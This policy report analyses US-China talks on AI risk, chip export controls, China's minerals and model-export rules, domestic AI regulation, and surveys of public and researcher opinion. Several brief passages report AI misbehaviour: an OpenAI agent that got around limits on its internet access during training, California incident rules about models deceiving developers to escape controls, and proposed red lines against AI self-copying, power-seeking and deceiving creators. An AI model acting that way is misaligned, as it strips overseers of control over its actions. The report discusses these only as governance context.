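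#### Humans in military decisions

Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen, also on November 20. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human involved.

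"Any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing a single target, while "major" operations might cover only the start of a campaign. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have yet to decide which actions are major and how much human participation is enough, or to explain how anyone would monitor compliance.

VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement. Xi's published sentence about human control is general and does not mention the armed forces. He may have agreed to the military point in conversation but preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have treated a general remark about control as a specific commitment. Until Beijing confirms the agreement, Bessent's account is good evidence of what Washington wants from China but much weaker evidence of what China has accepted.

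Even if Xi did agree, Bessent's phrase about humans being *involved* is weaker than the human *control* that Biden and Xi wrote of in Lima. An officer who approves every recommendation from a machine is involved in the decision but may not control it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. He also said that China's military wants AI partly to act faster than its adversaries, and a careful human check would slow it down.

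Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, also jointly declared in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The three countries agreed to discuss nuclear risks. The passages quoted by Global Times do not repeat the Lima pledge, though it would have fitted there. The newspaper also says three-way nuclear negotiations are neither fair nor realistic for now, because China's arsenal is so much smaller than those of the other two. China could make the same argument about limits on AI while it trails the United States.

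#### Next, Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The reported agenda is mostly about trade. The two countries still have to complete their tariff cuts and decide what happens when their trade truce runs out in January. Trump's "joint guardrails" could come up too, but neither government has announced a date for negotiating them.

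### Where the outcomes stand on the ladder

On the evidence so far, the talks have reached the two lowest rungs. The channel agreed in Washington is for exchanging incident reports, and the Lima statement limits one military use, as would the Shenzhen understanding. Bessent's hope of comparing ways to test models bears only slightly on the third rung, testing before release, because two governments can exchange advice on testing without requiring any company to test its models or hold back one that fails.

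None of these outcomes affects the pace or scale of frontier AI. The two governments have not capped the computing power used in training, agreed to give notice of large training runs, or limited how capable a developer's AI may be. Nor have they announced a promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, which is an early step in MIRI's staged plan.

Bessent cited this limit in arguing for the military agreement. He said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules. Agreements of this kind do not restrict the AI race, so they cannot show whether either government would give it up.

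After Shenzhen, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, about humanity losing control. Reports of the bilateral meetings don't mention any similar proposal.

### Declarations and votes with other countries

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is the strongest warning about AI that both governments have signed, and one of the oldest. In it, 28 countries and the European Union said that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. They also mentioned difficulties in controlling such models and keeping them aligned with what people intend. This comes close to describing a *shared danger*, but the signatories promised only to study the risks and develop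 policies that might differ by country.

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus. The United States led the first, in March, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and China co-sponsored it. China led the second, in July, on helping other countries build their own AI capacity, and the United States co-sponsored it. Both resolutions leave out military uses. The co-sponsorships show that the two governments can cooperate, but they don't show that either wants less AI, because both resolutions support spreading AI for development.

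China and the United States have both moved away from endorsing international statements on military AI. Both endorsed a call to action at the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries including the United States endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and both China and the United States declined.

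The Seoul blueprint included human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a principle Xi agreed to with Biden in Lima two months later. Beijing may have objected to other parts of the blueprint, or it may prefer to make such promises directly to Washington. Either way, a government that refuses to sign a text may still accept some of its principles.

The two governments also disagree about the UN's role. China has long wanted the UN to take the lead. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to approve the list of experts, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against it. At the Security Council in September 2026, the United States again rejected global governance of AI.

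Trump and Beijing differ on who should write the rules, which creates a problem for any larger agreement. Trump speaks of guardrails for "the two of us", while Beijing wants a process in which developing countries have a voice. MIRI's two-country council would suit Trump's preference better. Beijing could still accept a bilateral deal, since Xi has made bilateral promises before, but it would have to explain to other countries why only two had written the rules.

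### What scientists and former officials have agreed

Track 2 talks on AI have gone considerably further than the official ones. They involve scholars, scientists and former officials, who can discuss proposals that governments are not ready to make.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have come closest to recommending limits on development itself. The red lines proposed in Beijing in 2024 would bar AI systems from copying themselves, seeking power, improving themselves without human approval, helping build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceiving their creators. In Venice later that year, the participants asked countries to prepare together for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in 2025, they called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

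The rule on self-improvement resembles Amodei's proposed speed limit, and it would restrict what leading companies are now trying to do. Neither government has adopted it in the bilateral talks. The incident channel is a modest version of the joint preparation that scientists proposed in Venice, but the timing alone does not show that officials took the idea from them. The summer's incidents gave officials an obvious reason to set up a channel even without the scientists' proposal.

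Tsinghua's CISS and the Brookings Institution have held a separate series of talks on AI and national security since 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired US Marine general who was then president of Brookings, published paired essays about the talks in 2020. The essays discussed restrictions on weapons that use AI, including which targets should be off limits and how people should supervise the weapons. Participants have also worked on a shared glossary, which is useful because even the Chinese term for loss of control has no settled meaning.

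If these talks affected official policy, the Lima statement is the most likely example, because it concerns the kind of military question that participants had been discussing for years. It does not prove that the talks had influence, since the United States, Britain and France had already made the same pledge, and American diplomats could have proposed it without help from scholars.

Participants in Track 2 talks can also offer each other little beyond their own views. Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, according to Semafor's *Debatable*, which cites The New York Times. Anthropic has publicly called for cooperation with China on AI risk, but testing another country's most dangerous model requires more trust than these talks have created.

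### Do the talks build understanding or leave the race as it is?

Supporters of the talks usually see them as a basis for further work. A center at Fudan University wrote in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) that the Beijing summit helped the two countries approach AI issues more pragmatically. Wu Xinbo, also of Fudan, told Global Times that the presidents had reached consensus on a range of issues and that their working teams should now put it into practice. Analysts cited by CBS News said that the working groups set up in Washington could keep disputes from escalating. Semafor reports that US Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supports talks because he wants some kind of international agreement.

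Skeptics suspect that each side gets what it wants from the talks while continuing to build AI. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage, and Bessent's remarks support that reading.

Beijing may have a comparable motive. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that China needed to stop a spiral of additional export controls and that Trump was Xi's best option. Agreeing to discuss AI safety is an easy way for Xi to keep Trump friendly, whatever Xi thinks of AI's dangers.

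Senator Blumenthal takes AI risk seriously enough to have co-written the bill on testing the most advanced systems, but his concern has not led him to support an agreement with China. He told Semafor that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and expected a dialogue to involve theft of intellectual property.

The assurance game requires trust. Talks could build it, but only if they gave each side information that a cheating rival would find hard to fake. Inspections or verified reports of training runs might provide that information, but statements about human control do not, because a government racing to build superintelligence could make them just as easily.

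The skeptics therefore describe the record up to November 2026 better, though they may be wrong about what it will lead to. In a little over two years, the two governments went from exchanging complaints in Geneva to agreeing on an emergency channel, despite a long break in talks and a worsening chip dispute. If a serious incident frightened both governments, officials who had already met would find it easier to respond together.

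The channel will probably provide the next useful evidence. If the two governments define what counts as an incident and begin to report failures in their own laboratories, each will be giving its rival information it would rather keep to itself. That would be a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, but neither government has yet made it for the sake of AI safety.

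## What the two governments do: spending, chip controls and domestic rules

A government's conduct is usually better evidence of its beliefs than its statements are, because a government gives up very little by joining a dialogue and much more by paying for data centers, forgoing chip sales or restraining its own companies. The relevant conduct is what each government funds, denies the other and forbids at home.

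### What they fund

Private companies pay for most frontier AI in the United States, and the government mainly helps by making data centers easier to build. The day after his inauguration in January 2025, Trump hosted the launch of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in data centers. That July he ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of power. The Energy Department offered land for them at four of its sites.

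Direct federal spending is much smaller. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and its budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. The government also took an $8.9 billion stake in the chipmaker Intel, about 10 percent of the company. By comparison, Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. A government that saw a shared danger would probably spend more than that on safety and on ways to check what its rival is doing.

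Beijing relies more on state funds. The third phase of its national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and an AI investment fund that followed in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). The AI Plus plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some local governments had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers that run on Chinese chips.

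These sums are hard to compare, because some are targets, some are investments that may earn a return, and the American total is mostly private. They are also weak evidence of what either government thinks about superintelligence, since chips and data centers are useful for ordinary AI too, and either government might pay for them just to help its economy grow. But neither government is spending as if it expects to give up frontier AI.

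### Washington's chip controls

American chip controls are the clearest case of either government trying to deny the other frontier AI. They limit the computing power that Chinese developers can buy and place no limit on American developers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the chip controls, has given several reasons for them. According to BIS, the rules of October 2022 and October 2023 restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". In December 2024 the Biden administration added limits on chipmaking equipment and on the fast memory that AI chips use. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues concurrent rules*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes these rules as "aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI" and at weakening China's own chip industry.

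The Trump administration kept most of these controls. In May 2025 it dropped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. At the same time, it warned suppliers about training AI for Chinese companies. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would treat such work as a sign of possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

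The official reasons for the chip controls are military advantage, weapons and the American lead. They don't include the risk that a Chinese laboratory might lose control of its AI, although slower Chinese progress would reduce that risk too. This omission is better evidence of how the American government sees AI risk than the controls are, because a state in the game models wants its rival to stop no matter how safe it thinks AI is.

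#### Selling the H200

In January 2026 the administration loosened one chip control. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let Chinese customers apply to buy certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, which is powerful but not the company's best. Officials would decide on applications case by case.

Under the conditions, shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number sold to customers in the United States, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first. The US government also wanted 25 percent of the revenue, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips* (2026) notes.

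BIS justified the change by citing the need to maintain America's "technological superiority", which is close to the original reason for restricting chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said in a BIS press release (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The idea is that Chinese developers who depend on American chips give American companies money and influence.

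These sales are hard to reconcile with a belief that Chinese frontier AI endangers everyone, because Washington is letting China buy the means to build it in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The sales make more sense if Washington wants China to be behind and buying American products than if it wants China to have no frontier AI.

Beijing was slow to accept Nvidia's H200 chip. Reuters reported in January that customs officials had told agents the H200 was not permitted, though some large companies later received approval. In August Nvidia assumed no data center sales in China when it forecast revenue for the next quarter. Turning down the H200 is evidence that Beijing wants to be self-reliant rather than that it wants less AI, because it was also paying for domestic chips and had told state-funded data centers to stop using foreign ones. Chinese companies could also rent better chips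 abroad.

#### The rule of November 2026

The United States next targeted rentals. Since 2023, companies headquartered in China had been unable to buy the most advanced chips, even for use in other countries, but it was unclear whether they could rent time on someone else's chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centers there began to serve Chinese customers. BIS now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023.

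The new rule closes the gap by requiring suppliers to get a license before sending advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. Chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts this at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. At 16 bits per number, 12 million units is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. By a rough calculation, chips running at 40 percent of that speed would need about six weeks for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP and more than ten years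 for one of 10²⁶.

A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power, without a license, to train a model at the size where MIRI's ban would begin. To train a frontier model this way, it would have to combine several data centers that BIS did not count as linked. BIS seems to have aimed the rule at frontier AI in particular, but the rule is not a complete ban, because officials will review license applications case by case, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out.

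The effect could be large. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected nearly a third of China's advanced computing power to come from rented foreign data centers by the end of 2027, and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The day after the announcement, shares in the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell more than 6 percent, while shares in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose as much as 9 percent. Investors evidently expected China to respond by making more of its own chips.

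BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said more about the goal in a VOA article, where he praised the rule for protecting American leadership "in the race for super intelligence".

Domestic politics may explain the timing. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, attributed the rule to a controversy surrounding Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the best-known opponent of chip controls. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* cites a Politico report that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed BIS to write the rule and that Bessent pushed it through. Bessent was preparing to discuss shared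 AI risks with Beijing that week, so he apparently saw no conflict between asking China to cooperate on safety and making it harder for China to build AI.

### The dispute over distillation

Washington is also trying to keep Chinese developers from learning from American models. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory that accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said that distillation was the core of how the accused Chinese companies developed AI. The companies allegedly hid their identities behind resellers known as "transfer stations" and spread their requests across many services to avoid detection.

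The agencies advised American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers so the answers are less useful for training. This advice is milder than the sanctions some American officials had threatened in July. It depends on companies to protect their own products, which they already had commercial reasons to do.

Some details in the advisory are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek had released R1 and V3 by January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out that August and September. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, though the dates would still not fit. These discrepancies are a reason not to rely on the advisory's specifics, but they do not refute the general accusation,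 which American developers have also made.

The agencies' reasons for the advisory again concern the American lead. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that the agencies describe distillation as "threatening U.S. technological leadership" and that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said it could "close the gap" with American companies. The agencies also warn that better Chinese models could strengthen military and cyberattack capabilities, according to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*.

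China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusation had no basis in fact or law. A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said American companies had distilled Chinese models (China's Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026, in translation). The spokesperson threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but also said China was willing to discuss AI risks with Washington.

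The two governments disagree about whether the practice is theft. The ministry defends the technique, but much of the dispute is about terms of use and hidden identities, which that defense doesn't address. The ministry's complaint about access is consistent with what other Chinese officials say.

The advisory also supports ChinaTalk's point that an American slowdown would slow Chinese developers too. Officials cannot easily claim both that China makes most of its progress by copying and that it would race ahead as soon as American companies stopped. China could still develop other methods during a long pause, especially if it had more chips.

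### What China withholds

#### Minerals

China's strongest leverage over American technology is its control of minerals. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which is used in semiconductors, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024, just after Biden tightened the chip controls, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It added controls on seven rare earths in April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, and broadened them that October.

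Official Chinese statements give a military reason for the controls on rare earths. The Ministry of Commerce says in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Recent Economic and Trade Policies and Measures* that rare earths have important military uses, and it describes the controls as the legitimate act of a responsible country at a time of frequent conflict. Most outside observers saw the controls as retaliation, and the timing supports that view.

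One part of the October 2025 rules came close to targeting frontier AI. It required exporters to get case-by-case approval to sell rare earths for making advanced chips or for research on AI with potential military uses. Strict enforcement could have slowed chip production for American developers. But the rule did not require anyone to stop building AI, and Beijing suspended it within weeks, after Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce.

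Beijing has used the minerals mainly to bargain for access to technology. The Business Times describes a tacit understanding in which China kept exporting minerals and Washington held off on new technology restrictions. Beijing saw the November 2026 rule as a breach of this understanding, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But a week later the ministry extended its suspension of the minerals ban until January 27, 2027, roughly when the trade truce ends, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Sales to American military users remain banned.

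China's minerals policy resembles the American chip controls in that each government cites the other's military and restricts something the other needs, but their aims differ. The United States wants Chinese AI to progress more slowly, while China has so far used minerals to get American restrictions removed, which would help Chinese AI progress faster. There is little sign that China has tried to make the United States give up frontier AI.

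#### Advanced models

Chinese officials have praised Chinese developers' open-weight releases as a contribution to the world. But by July 2026 the commerce ministry was talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to Chinese AI, according to a Reuters report relayed in Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*.

A draft followed on October 16. It would add 23 AI technologies, including agents, chip designs and ways of coordinating more than 10,000 chips, to a list of restricted exports. It would cover any large model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten in certain assessments, according to The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels*. Reports differ on whether the model would also need to have been trained on "important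 data", a Chinese legal category that covers data relevant to national security.

The ministry's stated reasons for the export curbs include preventing attacks on critical infrastructure and making sure that "AI remains under human control", as quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The curbs are the only major trade restriction by either government that officials have justified partly as a way to keep AI under human control. That reason is plausible up to a point, because developers cannot withdraw open-weight models once they are released.

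But the details fit a commercial motive better. Foreigners could go on using the most powerful Chinese models through websites and apps. Open-source exports would get quick, sometimes automatic, approval, even though developers give up control of a model when they release it openly. Companies could train models of any size in China. Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing, told Reuters that the leadership prefers to keep research and intellectual property at home and sell access abroad. The business reporter Harsh Shivam notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) that the final rules will determine which transfers need approval.

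The draft could also unintentionally slow Chinese frontier AI somewhat, even though neither government is asking its own developers to hold back. Researchers at Chinese laboratories have asked whether they may still train their best models on foreign-owned servers. If they may not, Beijing would be blocking their access to the same overseas computing power that Washington is trying to cut off.

### What they forbid at home

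No US federal law limits how capable an AI model may be or how much computing power a company may use to train it. Federal law does ban some uses of AI. For example, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on September 29, 2026. It adds promises about internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies promised to supervise their frontier AI work more carefully, but none promised to reduce it.

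California has gone further than the federal government. Since January 2026, large developers there have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls, or where loss of control of a model injures someone. The legislature evidently thinks American systems could endanger Americans, but the law does not limit what developers may build as long as they meet these requirements.

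China has more binding national rules than the United States, and most of them apply to products. Under the registration rules for public chatbots and similar services, the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 346 generative AI services by March 2025. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, visibly and in the file's metadata. Rules on chatbots that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026.

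These rules show that Beijing is willing to burden its own companies, but not that it would give up capability, because none of them limits the size or ability of a model. A laboratory that keeps a model for internal research may not have to register it, though loss of control could begin during that research.

The computing thresholds in these rules look alike, but have very different consequences.

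| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order of 2023, now revoked | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer informs the government |
| California's law | 10²⁶ FLOP | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| China's draft export controls | 10²⁶ FLOP, or either of two other tests | The developer needs approval to transfer the technology abroad |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may train the model |

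Only MIRI's proposal, which no government has adopted, stops anyone from building.

### Pauses and holds in 2026

The best evidence that frontier developers can stop is that OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some of their training. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had taken a two-week pause in the training that prepares its newest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. After an agent got around limits on its internet access during training in September, OpenAI paused further training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

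These pauses gave up a few weeks, which is a significant part of a lead of several months. They are also evidence against Bessent's claim that America cannot pause because China won't. OpenAI paused because its own systems were misbehaving, even though Beijing had promised nothing. Under the argument for mutual restraint, a developer should react to danger in this way.

But OpenAI was managing a risk rather than giving up the technology. It was trying to fix its systems so that it could continue, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, six days after it restarted the large training run. No official ordered the pauses, so they are direct evidence about companies and only indirect evidence about Washington.

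In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not immediately tell who its users were, so it suspended both. Officials later eased the limits on Fable but kept Mythos restricted to selected American organizations, according to Outlook India.

Stopping a leading American developer from selling its best product is a real sacrifice, and goes further than anything in the September accord. But the officials excluded people by nationality and let trusted Americans continue using the models. This fits the *danger in the rival's hands* reading. A fear that Mythos might escape from anyone's control would not explain the exclusion, because that could happen with American users too. Anthropic could also continue developing its next models.

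Chinese officials drew a similar lesson from Mythos. Two sources told Reuters that officials feared the United States would use it to find weaknesses in Chinese software. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, argued that China should develop its own equivalent because the model was dangerous. Zhou is only one businessman, but critics of the argument for mutual restraint expect governments to react the same way when they learn how powerful AI has become.

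### Why a frightened government might build anyway

This conduct is consistent with both governments thinking AI is useful and its risks manageable, but also with both fearing AI and not trusting each other. As in the worked example, a state that sees a large danger may still build if it doubts that its rival will hold back. It would then fund data centers and chips, restrict its rival and avoid limits on its own developers, as a state that did not fear AI would.

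So the two governments' development of frontier AI does not prove what they believe about its risks. It is better evidence against Tegmark's prediction of unilateral bans than against the possibility of a deal with inspections.

A government that feared frontier AI would act differently from an indifferent one, even if it didn't trust its rival. It would fund ways to monitor large training runs so that it could tell whether the rival was cheating. It would also impose limits that barely reduced its lead, such as strict containment rules for agents in its own laboratories. And it might pass a law that capped training only if the other country did the same, which would give the rival a reason to respond while ensuring that the government that passed it didn't risk falling behind.

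Washington is already building part of the monitoring that a limit on frontier AI would need. Under the November rule, suppliers are expected to keep records of whether a foreign data center's customers belong to Chinese companies, and the AI Action Plan recommends using features on chips to check the chips' location. China's draft export controls would likewise require regulators to find out how much computation went into each leading model. Both governments could use such information to check compliance with a limit. For now, these measures are meant only to control what crosses each country's borders, and neither government has offered to show the other its own companies' records.

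## Surveys of researchers and the public in both countries

In surveys, people say directly what they think of AI, so their views don't have to be inferred from their conduct. Pollsters cannot survey Xi or Trump, and hardly any respondents make policy. But surveys can show how common fear of advanced AI is outside government, and whether the public would support a leader who wanted restraint.

News reports often merge three questions: whether AI does more good than harm, whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and whether anyone should slow or stop it. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers versions of all three. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5 percent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and about 64 percent found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major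 risk to humanity within five years. These figures add up to more than 100 percent, so some researchers held both of these seemingly conflicting views. Almost 40 percent wanted to slow the most advanced AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it.

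A sample of 103 is small, but a much larger survey found the same pattern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. About 68 percent thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms people were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes.

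### The same questions in both countries

The best-known comparison covers only the first question. The polling company Ipsos regularly asks people in about 30 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In 2024, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said yes, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which collects the Ipsos results, shows that the Chinese figure rose by nine percentage points between 2022 and 2025.

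The gap is large, but the survey question was about products. Someone in Shanghai who likes a translation app may fear superintelligence or may never have thought about it. The result is consistent with public support for the government's AI Plus program, but it shows very little about whether the Chinese public would want China to build AI that might escape control.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked more useful questions. In December 2025 they surveyed people in seven countries online, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two invented proposals at a time. The proposals' features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Here the proposals varied in whether the rules aimed at "people's safety against AI harms" or at innovation, whether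 governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Each respondent compared nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

Across the seven countries, people were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. This effect was roughly four times that of either of the proposals' other two features. The Chinese and American results differed from each other and from the seven-country average.

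| Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI require regulation? (average on a scale from 1 to 7) | 5.59 | 5.40 |
| Should rules aim at safety or innovation? | A lean towards safety that could be chance | Safety |
| Should governments or technology firms write them? | Governments | Governments |
| Should they be national or international? | National | No clear preference |

The averages in the first row are too close to rank, especially because Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute the higher ratings to differences in how people in different countries use rating scales. The Chinese preference for safety falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.072), but it is significant without the survey weights, which adjust for groups that the sample over- or under-represents. Chinese respondents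 probably did prefer safety, but less strongly than Americans.

The last row is discouraging for supporters of a mutual halt. China and the United States, which would have to agree to it, were the only two of the seven countries where people did not prefer international rules. But "international level" may have made respondents think of a UN agency, and people who dislike that idea might still accept a deal between two presidents. The experiment also didn't include a limit on frontier AI.

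One result supports part of the argument for mutual restraint, the claim that seeing the danger makes people want restraint. People who saw AI as risky, or its consequences as unpredictable, preferred safety over innovation more strongly than others did. But the restraint here was only regulation aimed at safety, and the respondents had no rival to worry about or lead to lose.

### How far to trust the Chinese answers

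Online panels in China reach urban and educated people more easily than others. Ipsos warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Lundgren and Tallberg set quotas for age, gender and education, but not for urban or rural residence. In their Chinese sample, 46 percent of respondents were in the highest of three education groups. That group still made up at least a third of the sample after weighting, because no Chinese respondent's weight was below 0.75. In the 2020 census, about a fifth of Chinese adults had been to college. The survey and census categories may not match exactly, but the difference is large.

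The skew in the Chinese sample could bias the results in either direction. Across the seven countries, support for regulating AI rose with education, so the Chinese sample may overstate that support. But elite respondents, those with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than other people, so a sample with more farmers and factory workers might have shown a clearer Chinese preference for safety.

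Inattention is probably a smaller problem. One item on the questionnaire told people to select only "Radio" and "TikTok" from a list of news sources, whatever they used. In China 31 percent failed this check, compared with 43.5 percent in the United States. Leaving out everyone who failed hardly changed the results.

Chinese respondents may also hide what they think. They can choose between safety and innovation at fairly little risk, because the Party says it wants both. Choosing between government and companies is more sensitive, and the preference for government was stronger in China than in any of the other countries. Some respondents may have given the answer that seemed safe. Pollsters would have more reason to doubt answers about whether China should abandon a national goal, such as exploring paths to AGI.

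Translation adds another difficulty, because the Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security. The phrase "against AI harms" narrows the meaning, but a Chinese respondent might still think of leaked personal data or foreign hackers while an American thinks of a dangerous machine. "Risk" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to losing a job or to losing control of an AI system. Even with perfect samples, the two publics may not have answered the same question.

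### What Americans say about catastrophe and about slowing down

In October 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 percent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63 percent said it was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for people to control. Of those who had used chatbots, 85 percent found them at least somewhat helpful.

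Taken literally, these answers mean that the public thinks AI is far more likely to destroy humanity than most AI researchers do, since researchers usually put the chance well below one half. But some people probably say "somewhat likely" when they mean that something could happen. The answers show that Americans are familiar with the idea of AI destroying humanity and that most of them don't find it absurd, but they don't reliably measure how large people think the risk is.

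In the autumn of 2025, a survey for the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. Of these, 64 percent said either that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute wants a ban, so it had an interest in the result.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI separately from support for banning it. The statements about slowing AI covered public campaigns and government regulation. Those about banning it included a ban on AI smarter than humans and a *global* ban on data centers large enough to train such AI. The two sets differ in scope as well as severity. A global ban would bind China, but someone who supports "government regulation" that slows AI may be thinking only of the United States. A difference in support between the two could therefore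 reflect attitudes to China as much as attitudes to AI.

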